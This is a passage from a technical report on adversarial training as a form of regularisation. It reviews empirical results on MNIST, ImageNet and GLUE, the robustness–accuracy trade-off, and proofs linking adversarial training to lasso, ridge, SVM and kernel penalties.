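Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples might make good training data. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST, mixing in adversarial examples from a pool that they kept refreshing as the network changed, and got a test error below 1.2 per cent. A network of the same size got 1.6 per cent with weight decay alone and about 1.3 per cent with carefully applied dropout. But the improvement appeared only when they also perturbed the outputs of each layer and trained the layers above on the result, and perturbing the higher layers seemed to help more than perturbing the image. Their result, which they called preliminary, therefore supports training on perturbed layer outputs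 together with adversarial images, rather than on the images alone.

Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed only the input. Half of their training loss came from clean MNIST digits and half from the same digits after a one-step attack with ε = 0.25. In a maxout network that already used dropout, this lowered the test error from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent. The difference is ten of the 10,000 test digits, which could easily be chance.

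Their larger network gives better evidence. With 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, it overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14 per cent without adversarial training. With adversarial training, the error averaged 0.782 per cent over five runs, or 36 fewer mistakes. Adversarial training therefore more than made up for the harm done by the extra units, as one expects of a regulariser in the practical sense. Validation error on clean examples had levelled off while validation error on adversarial examples was still changing, so they used the latter to decide when to stop training. The final error was statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79 per cent that a different kind of network had reached using dropout and no adversarial examples.

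Adversarial training also reduced the error under the one-step attack from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on random noise of the same size. Adding or subtracting ε at random for each pixel left the error under attack at 86.2 per cent, and noise drawn uniformly from between −ε and ε left it at 90.4. Random changes mostly cancel out, so training on them rarely produced hard examples. These figures are all for error under attack, so we can't tell from them whether noise would also have lowered clean error. And since the attack had only one step, the 17.9 per cent figure may overstate the network's robustness.

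### Lower test error on photographs and text

For several years nobody could repeat the gain on large sets of photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) first confirmed that adversarial training could lower accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized network, reached 81.7 per cent accuracy after ordinary training but only 78.2 per cent after training only on PGD examples with a radius of 4/255. They suspected that perturbed and clean images have different statistics, and that a network trained on one kind is poorly adjusted to the other. When they switched to clean images for the last part of training, B3 ended 0.2 points below ordinary training, and the larger B7 ended 0.3 points above it.

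AdvProp changes batch normalisation, the part of a network that rescales each activation using its mean and variance. Suppose a unit's activation has a mean of 1 on clean images and 3 on perturbed ones, with a variance of 1 in both cases. Pooled in equal numbers, the activations have a mean of 2 and a variance of 2. After rescaling, the clean images average −0.71 and the perturbed ones +0.71, so neither kind is centred at zero. AdvProp instead keeps separate statistics for clean and perturbed images. The two kinds share all the other weights, and both contribute to the training loss. At test time the network uses only the clean statistics.

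AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy from 84.5 to 85.2 per cent. Networks smaller than B4 gained at most 0.4 points and those larger than B4 gained at least 0.6, which is consistent with the idea that adversarial examples prevent overfitting. The gains were greater on difficult images. On a version of ImageNet with fog, blur and similar corruptions, B7's error score fell by 6.5 points to 52.9.

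The extra accuracy takes a lot of computing. With a five-step attack, each batch needs about seven passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that when such a run was cut to 15 epochs (passes through the training data) to save computing, accuracy dropped severely, to 66.8 per cent. The paper introduces a variant that needs less computing and aims to keep the benefit.

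In language, clean error often falls without any special normalisation. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned pretrained language models, which represent each word or word fragment as a list of numbers called an embedding. Swapping words can change a sentence's meaning, so they perturbed the embeddings instead, within a small radius. Many of the resulting inputs correspond to no possible text, but Zhu and colleagues wanted better predictions, so the attacks didn't need to be realistic. Ordinary PGD training uses only the last of its $K$ perturbations to update the parameters. FreeLB averages the parameter gradients from all $K$ steps, which takes almost no extra computation because the attack computes gradients anyway.

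On GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, FreeLB raised the overall score of the model BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of the stronger RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. With RoBERTa-large, the validation score for judging whether sentences are grammatical, a task with 8,500 training examples, rose from 67.6 to 71.1. The score for judging whether one sentence implies another, a task with 393,000 examples, rose only from 90.2 to 90.6. This fits the view that the method helps most when data are scarce, but on a paraphrase task with only 3,700 examples, FreeLB slightly lowered BERT-base's test score.

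### Higher test error on ordinary benchmarks

In Mądry and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, PGD training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points, as the table above shows. A narrower network's accuracy fell further, from 92.7 to 79.4 per cent. On MNIST, very small networks trained against PGD gave every digit the same label, although the same networks learned to classify the digits under ordinary training. A boundary that stays well away from every training example can need a more complicated shape than one that only separates the examples, and a small network may not be able to produce it.

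Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, varied the perturbation radius. They also trained on batches that were half clean and half perturbed, to test whether the loss of accuracy came from leaving out clean images.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, half perturbed | Clean accuracy, all perturbed | Robust accuracy, all perturbed |
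|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.31% | 99.43% | 99.36% | 95.05% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 99.31% | 99.22% | 98.99% | 92.86% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.31% | 99.17% | 97.37% | 89.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 92.20% | 90.13% | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 92.20% | 88.27% | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.20% | 84.72% | 79.57% | 41.93% |

Mixing in clean images recovers part of the lost accuracy but usually reduces robustness somewhat. On MNIST, the smallest radius gives 5 to 12 more correct classifications out of 10,000, too few to mean much, and larger radii reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, every radius in the table reduces accuracy.

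Tsipras and colleagues also varied the number of training examples. With few examples, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, clearly on MNIST and less so on photographs. As they added data, the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training reduced clean accuracy. Many weak signals in a small sample are accidental, so ignoring them helps a classifier. With more data, ordinary training can separate the real weak signals from the accidental ones, but adversarial training still suppresses both.

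### The trade-off argument

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that in some problems no amount of data removes the conflict. In their construction, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 0.95, and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. With $d$ = 10,000 and $\eta$ = 0.03, a single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all of them has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches $y$ 99.9 per cent of the time. A classifier can therefore beat the strong feature by averaging the weak ones.

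An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 2η = 0.06 can lower every weak feature by 0.06 when $y$ is +1 and raise it by the same amount when $y$ is −1. This gives the weak features exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label, so the averaging classifier is wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95 per cent of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

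The theorem covers every possible classifier. If its clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For $p$ = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19 per cent. The proof works because the attack makes common inputs look like rare ones. In clean data, the strong feature contradicts the weak ones on 5 per cent of inputs, and on those inputs the weak ones are right. A classifier that is wrong on only 1 per cent of all inputs can be wrong on at most a fifth of these, so it must follow the weak features on at least four fifths of them. Under attack, the features contradict each other in the same way on 95 per cent of inputs, but now the strong feature is right. The classifier still follows the weak features on at least four fifths of these inputs, so it is right on at most a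 fifth of them, or 19 per cent of all inputs. If some of its permitted errors were on the other clean inputs instead, that figure would be lower.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this adversary doesn't make proper adversarial examples, because it changes which label is most probable. In the numerical example, shifting the weak features typically makes the odds in favour of the new label more than three million to one, even after allowing for the strong feature. Anyone who knew the clean distribution and saw the perturbed input would choose the new label, and it seems odd to count that as an error. The objection depends, as its proponents grant, on defining the correct label by the distribution. If people judge by the strong feature alone and can't perceive a shift of 0.06, the label hasn't changed for them.

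Tsipras and colleagues found some resemblance between the construction and real data when they trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST. The ordinary classifier put weight even on pixels that were weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored them. As they added pixels to ordinary training, starting with the most predictive, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

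Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made the trade-off adjustable. They write robust error as clean error plus boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that a permitted perturbation would push across the boundary. The spam filter from the first section had a clean error of zero and a boundary error of one half. Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

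$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} D\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ measures how far the perturbation changes the network's output probabilities and β sets how much that counts. The added term is a penalty, so TRADES is regularisation in the formal sense by design. (Virtual adversarial training, an earlier method, uses a similar penalty.) A larger β buys robustness, usually at the expense of clean accuracy. TRADES won a 2018 competition on robust image recognition with about 2,000 entries, but *Auto-ART* cites later work by Li and colleagues showing that under some settings it, too, produces networks whose gradients mislead the attacker.

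### More data, and robust overfitting

Even where an accurate and robust classifier exists, finding it can take more examples than finding one that is only accurate. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) studies two Gaussian classes with $d$ features. In this model, one example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows roughly with $\sqrt{d}$, whatever the training method.

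Noise in a classifier's weights does little harm on clean inputs because it mostly cancels, but an adversary can make its effects add up. Suppose each of 10,000 features has a mean of +1 or −1, with the signs reversed for the other class, and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner that doesn't know the means uses a single training example, multiplied by its label, as the weights. On new inputs the score averages 10,000 in the correct direction and typically varies by 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right. But the weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4, so an ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.5 can shift the score by 0.5 × 4 × 10,000 = 20,000. If the learner averages 100 examples instead, the noise shrinks, the average size of the weights falls to about 1, and the adversary can shift the score by only 5,000.

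Rice and colleagues (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that when large networks are adversarially trained on limited data, robust test error reaches its minimum partway through training and then rises, while robust training error keeps falling. Ordinary image classifiers can usually train to the end without their test error rising. Stopping at the minimum reduced robust test error about as much as nearly all the improvements to adversarial training proposed since PGD, and standard regularisers such as weight decay didn't do significantly better than early stopping. So adversarial training can reduce overfitting on clean data and still overfit its own objective, in which case it needs regularisation too.

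### What separates the gains from the losses

The effect of the perturbation radius depends on how far apart the classes are. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a change of 0.1 destroys little information, whereas on CIFAR-10 even 2/255 is enough to reduce accuracy. Radius doesn't explain everything, because on MNIST Goodfellow and colleagues improved accuracy with ε = 0.25, while Tsipras and colleagues lost a little with 0.2. Goodfellow and colleagues used a weaker, one-step attack and a network that made more mistakes without adversarial training, so there was more overfitting to correct.

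The amount of data matters relative to the size of the network. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy on small MNIST samples and on several small language tasks. AdvProp also improved it on ImageNet, a large dataset, but its gains grew with the size of the network, and a larger network can overfit a larger dataset. The language models were also already pretrained, so they had relatively little to learn from the fine-tuning data. None of these studies varied pretraining separately, and it may explain part of the difference between text and images.

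Separate normalisation statistics for clean and perturbed images allowed AdvProp to improve accuracy on ImageNet, where earlier attempts to train on a plain mixture of the two had lowered it. AdvProp's final classifier uses the clean statistics, but the attacks during training target the network with the perturbed-image statistics. The method therefore doesn't minimise the adversarial risk of the classifier people use, and its success supports using adversarial examples as extra training data more than it supports adversarial training as this report defines it. When researchers did minimise adversarial risk on photographs, with a full training set and a radius large enough to give useful robustness, clean error nearly always rose.

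### Clean and robust accuracy in 2026

Current figures usually come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended image classifiers with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of the leaderboard's 186 models with that of ordinary networks. The last column below gives the average difference for the models whose exact architecture also has a published result as an ordinary network.

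| Benchmark and radius | Most robust model, clean accuracy | Most robust model, robust accuracy | Average change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | −8.5 points |

The top-ranked network on CIFAR-10 is by Amini and colleagues in Bunzel's comparison and by Bartoldson and colleagues in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Both networks have the same basic architecture. The newest model in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024, so the field's best results may be somewhat better than these.

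Since Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 45.8 per cent to 75.3 per cent, against stronger attacks. Clean accuracy also rose, from 87.3 to 93.6 per cent, so some of the early loss in clean accuracy was avoidable. But the newer networks are much larger, and about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ comparison used extra training data, so the improvement doesn't show that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy disappears, all else being equal.

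The averages in the last column are also rough, because Bunzel took the ordinary networks' accuracies from published papers and model collections, which used different training recipes, instead of retraining the networks. Among robust models with an exact match, the one that did best relative to its ordinary counterpart was on ImageNet, with a lead of 0.39 points. On CIFAR-10, every robust model with an exact match had lower clean accuracy than its counterpart, by at least 2.2 points under the ℓ∞ limit and 0.8 under the ℓ2 limit.

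## Linear models, where adversarial training equals a penalty

For a linear model, the dual norm of the weights gives the exact effect of the worst perturbation. Adversarial training can therefore be written as an ordinary training objective that contains this norm and no adversary. Whether this objective is exactly a lasso-type problem or only resembles one depends on the loss and on what the adversary may change.

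### The worst perturbation in linear regression

Suppose a linear model with weights $w$ predicts a number $y$ from features $x$. Its residual is $r = y - x^\top w$, and its loss is $r^2$. If an adversary adds δ to the input, the residual becomes $r - \delta^\top w$. By the definition of the dual norm, $\delta^\top w$ lies between $-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ and $+\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, so

$$|r - \delta^\top w| \le |r| + \varepsilon\|w\|_*.$$

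The adversary can always reach this limit. Some perturbation of radius ε shifts the prediction by the full $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, and its negative shifts the prediction equally far the other way. The adversary picks whichever of the two moves the prediction away from $y$. Squaring both sides gives the central identity:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \big(y - (x+\delta)^\top w\big)^2 = \big(|r| + \varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2.$$

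A linear model with weights $(2, -1)$ predicts 1 for the input $x = (1, 1)$. If the target is $y = 2$, the residual is 1 and the squared loss is 1. An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.1 moves the input to (0.9, 1.1), where the prediction is 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7. The residual grows by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights, 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so the loss rises to 1.3² = 1.69. An ℓ2 adversary with the same radius can add only 0.1 × √5 ≈ 0.22 to the residual, which raises the loss to about 1.50.

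Since each training example has its own adversary, adversarial training minimises the average of these terms:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(|r_i| + \varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2.$$

Ribeiro and colleagues extended the identity to any convex loss that meets a mild continuity condition. The perturbation can move the score $s$ anywhere between $s - \varepsilon\|w\|_*$ and $s + \varepsilon\|w\|_*$. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the endpoints, so the worst-case loss is the larger of the losses at these two scores.

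### How close this is to the lasso and ridge regression

Expanding the square gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^2 \;+\; 2\varepsilon\|w\|_* \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |r_i| \;+\; \varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2.$$

In the example, the three terms are 1, 0.6 and 0.09 under the ℓ∞ limit and about 1, 0.45 and 0.05 under the ℓ2 limit.

Under the ℓ∞ limit, the middle term looks like a lasso penalty with λ equal to 2ε times the average absolute residual. Unlike the lasso's constant λ, this one shrinks as the model fits the data better. Under the ℓ2 limit, the last term is a ridge penalty, but in the example it is only a ninth of the middle term, which contains the unsquared norm. Ridge regression shrinks the weights without ever making them all exactly zero, because the squared norm is flat at zero. The unsquared norm has the same slope however small the weights get, so a strong enough ℓ2 adversary makes them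 all zero.

Ribeiro and colleagues give conditions under which the differences disappear. The features must average zero, the outputs must be positive, and the weights must be small enough that no prediction can exceed its target. Every residual is then positive, so the average absolute residual is just the average residual. The predictions average zero because the features do, so the average residual equals the mean of $y$ whatever the weights are. The middle term therefore becomes a constant times the norm, so the ℓ∞ problem has the same solution as the lasso for some λ, and the ℓ2 problem has the same solution as ridge regression for some λ. No general formula converts ε into λ.

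These conditions are rather artificial. Most people would add an intercept to a model whose targets are all positive, and the residuals would then have both signs. But Ribeiro and colleagues also show that if the features are distributed symmetrically around zero, the match holds approximately without the conditions on the outputs and weights.

A standard dataset records ten measurements for each of 442 diabetes patients and how far the disease later progressed. On this data, the lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training produce almost indistinguishable sets of coefficients as λ and the adversary's radius vary, and both set some coefficients to exactly zero. ℓ2 adversarial training resembles ridge regression until the radius reaches about 0.3, where all its coefficients collapse to zero, as Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön observed in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022). The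 ridge coefficients only decay slowly.

### Adversaries that give an exact penalty

The match is inexact because each example has its own budget and the squared loss weights large residuals more than small ones. Other combinations of adversary and loss do give exactly the original loss plus a penalty.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, limited the adversary feature by feature. Arrange the training data in a matrix $X$ with one row per example and one column per feature. The adversary may change column $j$ by any vector of length at most $c_j$, which would suit a measuring instrument whose total error over the whole dataset is known. The loss is the length of the vector of residuals, without the square. The worst case is then exactly

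$$\|y - Xw\|_2 + \sum_j c_j |w_j|.$$

The proof uses the triangle inequality. Changing column $j$ can lengthen the residual vector by at most $c_j|w_j|$, so changing all the columns can lengthen it by at most $\sum_j c_j|w_j|$. The adversary reaches this bound by pointing every column's change along the residual vector, with signs chosen so that each change lengthens it.

Suppose two examples have residuals 3 and 4, so the residual vector has length 5. The weights are (2, −1), and the adversary may change each column by a vector of length at most 0.1. It changes the first column by (−0.06, −0.08) and the second by (0.06, 0.08). The residuals grow to 3.18 and 4.24, and the length of the residual vector grows to 5.3. The adversary makes larger changes to the second example, which the model already predicted worse.

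When all the $c_j$ are equal, this objective is the square-root lasso, which has the same solutions as the ordinary lasso with a different λ. Xu and colleagues used the equivalence between adversarial training and this penalty to explain why the lasso drops features. Roughly, a feature keeps a nonzero weight only if it stays relevant under every permitted change to its column. If the adversary instead has one budget for the whole matrix, measured by the square root of the sum of all squared changes, the penalty becomes the ℓ2 norm of the weights, which ridge regression squares.

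Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, worked out for which losses and adversaries the worst-case loss exactly equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty. When the adversary has a separate budget for each example, the two are equal if the loss is the sum of the absolute residuals or the largest absolute residual. They are not equal for the ℓp norms in between, including the ℓ2 norm behind least squares.

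The two-example dataset shows why. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 per example, both residuals grow by 0.3. The length of the residual vector rises from 5 to 5.42 if they start at 3 and 4, but only to 5.31 if they start at 0 and 5. A penalty on the weights would have to add the same amount in both cases, because the weights are the same. The sum of absolute residuals does rise by the same amount in both cases, from 7 to 7.6 and from 5 to 5.6.

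For this adversary and the ℓ2 loss, Bertsimas and Copenhaver proved that the added amount lies between $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ and $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. With 10,000 examples, the upper limit is a hundred times the lower. They also showed that when the equivalence fails, there are datasets on which no penalty strength λ gives the same weights as adversarial training at a given radius. On the diabetes data, though, the two methods give nearly the same solutions.

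| What the adversary may change | Loss | What training minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Each example by ε | Average squared residual | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\lvert r_i\rvert + \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*)^2$, not loss plus penalty |
| Each example by ε | Sum of absolute residuals | $\sum_i \lvert r_i\rvert + n\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$ |
| Each feature's column by $c_j$ | Length of residual vector | $\lVert r\rVert_2 + \sum_j c_j\lvert w_j\rvert$ |
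| The whole matrix by ε | Length of residual vector | $\lVert r\rVert_2 + \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$ |

Wasserstein distributional robustness lets the adversary change the distribution of the data within a set Wasserstein distance. The 2-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Suppose the adversary can move only the features and must stay within a 2-Wasserstein distance of ε. Its best attack moves each example by a distance proportional to that example's residual, which raises the root-mean-square residual by exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. If we measure distances in the ℓ∞ norm, minimising this worst case is the square-root lasso again. For the root-mean-square loss, adversarial training therefore equals an exact penalty when the adversary can share its budget among the examples, but not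 when each example has a separate budget.

### Support vector machines and the separability condition

A support vector machine uses the hinge loss, $\max(1 - ys, 0)$, which is zero once the score $s$ is on the correct side by at least 1. Practitioners normally add a penalty on the weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, showed that an adversary can produce this penalty if all the examples share one budget $c$, so that the lengths of the perturbations add up to at most $c$. Provided that no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly,

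$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\; \sum_i \text{hinge}_i(\delta_i) \;=\; \sum_i \text{hinge}_i(0) + c\|w\|_*.$$

The adversary can use the whole budget on one misclassified example. Suppose $c\|w\|_*$ is 0.5 and an example has $ys = -0.2$, and so a hinge loss of 1.2. The attack lowers $ys$ to −0.7 and raises the loss to 1.7, which adds the full 0.5 to the total loss. Splitting the budget among several examples can't add more, because the hinge loss never rises by more than $ys$ falls.

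If the data aren't separable, every choice of weights misclassifies at least one example. If they are separable, some weights put every example far from the boundary on the correct side, and part of the attack then doesn't raise the loss. For instance, an example with $ys = 1.3$ has a loss of zero, and an attack that lowers $ys$ by 0.5 raises its loss only to 0.2. In this case the penalty formula gives only an upper bound on the increase in loss.

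This can change the solution. Suppose there is one feature, with one example of each class at +1 and −1, and the budget is 0.1. The penalised problem is to minimise $0.1w + 2\max(1-w, 0)$, which gives $w = 1$. The adversary can lower $ys$ from $w$ to at most $0.9w$, so every weight above about 1.11 has a worst-case loss of zero. The penalty chooses one moderate weight, but the adversary leaves arbitrarily large ones equally good. (A Wasserstein adversary gets around this. It can move a tiny fraction of the probability very far, so the part of the move that it wastes becomes negligible and the penalty is exact for separable data too.)

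Sharing the budget also makes this adversary much weaker than the one in ordinary adversarial training. If each of $m$ examples could move by $c$, the perturbations could total as much as $mc$. Xu and colleagues considered this overly conservative because it assumes that every example receives its worst-case perturbation at once.

They used their result to connect the two senses of regularisation. Suppose we can pair each test example with a training example that has the same label and lies within a distance $c$. The test set is then a perturbed copy of the training set, and the worst-case training loss is an upper limit on the test loss. They proved that as the data grow, the share of test examples that can be paired approaches one. This is a reason to expect a penalty that protects against perturbations to also help on new data without an attacker.

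The argument may need an enormous amount of data, though. The proof divides the input space into small cells and requires each cell to contain nearly equal numbers of training and test examples. With only ten features on a scale from 0 to 1 and $c = 0.5$, there are about 280 million cells for each label.

### Logistic regression, where the penalty can fade

With the logistic loss and a separate ℓ∞ budget for each example, adversarial training minimises the average of

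$$\log\!\big(1 + e^{-(y_i s_i - \varepsilon\|w\|_1)}\big).$$

The ℓ1 norm is inside the loss, whereas ordinary ℓ1 weight decay adds it outside. Goodfellow and colleagues considered this the most important difference between the two. For the spam filter from the first section, an adversary with ε = 0.1 lowers $ys$ by 0.7 on every message. The effect on the loss depends on how confident the filter was:

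| $ys$ before the attack | Loss before | Loss under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 (confidently wrong) | 6.002 | 6.701 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 (barely right) | 0.437 | 0.744 | 0.31 |
| 6 (confidently right) | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

An ℓ1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 would add 0.7 in every row. The adversary's penalty nearly disappears for examples the model classifies with a large margin and applies almost in full to those it gets wrong. The penalty therefore persists when a model is too simple for its data, and Goodfellow and colleagues warned that adversarial training makes such underfitting worse.

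Once the penalty has faded, it no longer limits the size of the weights. If every training example keeps a positive margin even under attack, doubling all the weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss. Adversarial training then still influences the direction of the weight vector, and so the orientation of the decision boundary, but the vector's length grows without limit unless weight decay is added.

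Goodfellow and colleagues argued that weight decay is also more pessimistic when there are several classes. It treats each class's score as if the adversary could attack it separately, but a single perturbation usually can't align with all the weight vectors at once. They expected it to overestimate the damage even more in a network with hidden layers. When they trained maxout networks on MNIST, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck with more than 5 per cent error on the training set. The coefficient isn't directly comparable with ε, because the penalty adds up the weights of every unit in the layer. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but didn't improve its test error.

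### Radii that are too small or too large to matter

In linear regression, the weights can stop depending on the radius altogether. With the single example $x = (1, 1)$, $y = 2$ and an ℓ∞ adversary, we need only consider weights that are zero or positive. If they add up to $t$, with $t$ at most 2, the worst-case loss is

$$\big(2 - t + \varepsilon t\big)^2 = \big(2 - (1-\varepsilon)t\big)^2.$$

For any ε below 1, the best choice is $t = 2$, which fits the example exactly. Once ε exceeds 1, the best choice jumps to $t = 0$, and the model ignores its input. Ridge regression on the same example gives $t = 4/(2+\lambda)$, which shrinks smoothly as λ grows and fits the example exactly only when λ is zero.

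Ribeiro and colleagues located both thresholds for datasets of any size. The weights are all zero if and only if

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{\big\|\sum_i y_i x_i\big\|}{\sum_i |y_i|},$$

where the norm in the numerator is the one that limits the adversary. With one example this is simply the norm of $x$. An adversary with that radius can move the input to the origin, where every linear model predicts zero, so the features are no use.

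The other threshold applies when there are more features than examples. Many choices of weights then fit the training data exactly, and the one with the smallest norm is called the minimum-norm interpolator. Theorists have studied it closely because it can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well, as large neural networks often do. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that this interpolator is also a solution of adversarial training for every radius up to a threshold $\bar\varepsilon$.

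We can find the threshold by asking when it pays to give up a perfect fit. Suppose the model lets the residual of example $i$ grow by a small amount $\eta$, and this reduces the norm of the weights by $\alpha_i\eta$. The smaller norm reduces the adversary's effect on all $n$ examples, saving $n\varepsilon\alpha_i\eta$ in total, while the worse fit costs $\eta$. The perfect fit is therefore best as long as $n\varepsilon|\alpha_i| \le 1$ for every example, which gives

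$$\bar\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n\max_i|\alpha_i|}.$$

Ridge regression has no such threshold, because the squared loss hardly rises when a residual first moves away from zero. A slightly less accurate fit is therefore always worth accepting for smaller weights.

In an experiment with 60 artificial data points and 200 features, the training error fell abruptly to zero at the predicted radius. Even without adversarial training, a minimum-norm interpolator has the lowest possible adversarial risk on its training data for any radius up to $\bar\varepsilon$. As Ribeiro and colleagues added features in their experiments, $\bar\varepsilon$ grew relative to the size of the inputs, and the interpolators also became more robust on test data. But the improvement depends on matching the norm to the attack. If the interpolator minimises the ℓ2 norm and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget, adding features can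 make it more fragile.

However, adversarial training with a radius below $\bar\varepsilon$ does nothing to stop the model from fitting noise. In predicting a wheat trait from 1,000 genetic markers, the lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training, both with well-chosen settings, did significantly better than the minimum ℓ1-norm interpolator. With many more markers, the three performed about equally well.

### A radius that doesn't depend on the noise

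To choose λ for the lasso, one needs to know how noisy the data are. Suppose the outputs come from a true linear model plus a vector of noise $e$. The standard guarantee on the lasso's prediction error requires λ to exceed $3\|X^\top e\|_\infty/n$, so if the noise is ten times as large, λ has to be ten times as large as well. Ribeiro and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for ℓ∞ adversarial training, which requires

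$$\varepsilon > \frac{3\|X^\top e\|_\infty}{\|e\|_1}.$$

Here the noise appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so its size cancels. The reason is visible in the expanded square, whose middle term acts like a lasso penalty with λ equal to 2ε times the average absolute residual. Noisier data have larger residuals, so the penalty adjusts to the noise automatically. The square-root lasso has the same advantage.

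For Gaussian noise, a suitable radius is proportional to $\sqrt{(\log p)/n}$, where $p$ is the number of features. The radius depends on the scale of the features but not on the variance of the noise. With this radius, the upper bound on prediction error is of the same order as for a lasso tuned using the known variance. On the wheat data, Ribeiro and colleagues set the radius by substituting random numbers for the unknown noise. The predictions were about as good as those of a lasso whose λ they chose by cross-validation, which tests many values on held-out parts of the data.

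This radius shrinks as data accumulate, becoming ten times smaller when the dataset grows from 100 to 10,000 examples. A defender can't shrink the radius like this, because more training data don't weaken the attacker. The gap between the best radius for clean error and the radius needed for defence therefore widens as the dataset grows. This fits Tsipras and colleagues' finding that adversarial training of neural networks at a fixed radius improves clean accuracy only when there are few training examples.

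### Kernels

Kernel methods extend these results to curved functions. They map each input $x$ to a list of features $\phi(x)$, which may be infinitely long, and fit a model that is linear in those features. The model's norm $\|f\|_{\mathcal H}$ is large for functions that vary sharply. The calculations use only the kernel, which is a similarity score between pairs of inputs, so there is no need to compute the features.

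An adversary that perturbs the input of such a model faces a hard problem, because the output is no longer linear in $x$. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the adversary perturb the features instead. Since the model is linear in them, the identity returns:

$$\max_{\|d\|_{\mathcal H}\le\varepsilon}\big(y - \langle f, \phi(x)+d\rangle\big)^2 = \big(|y - f(x)| + \varepsilon\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\big)^2.$$

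Most perturbations of the features don't correspond to any real input, so this adversary is stronger than one who can change only the input. Its worst-case loss is an upper limit on the damage from input attacks within a matching radius. With the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|x-x'\|_2^2}$, for example, two inputs 0.07 apart are 0.1 apart in feature space. Training with a feature radius of 0.1 therefore covers every change to the input of length up to 0.07. (Support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel don't have an exact equivalence of this kind, because the kernel makes any training set separable.)

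Here too the radius can be set without knowing the noise. For common kernels, Ribeiro and colleagues make it proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. This gives an upper bound on the error of order $\sigma R/\sqrt{n}$, where σ is the size of the noise and $R$ is the norm of the true function. Kernel ridge regression has the same bound if its user knows the ratio of σ to $R$ and sets λ accordingly. Otherwise its bound is of order $(\sigma^2 + R^2)/\sqrt{n}$, which is about ten times as large when $R = 1$ and σ = 0.1, ignoring constants. These bounds apply to the error at the training inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues expect the same rates for new inputs but leave the proof for later.

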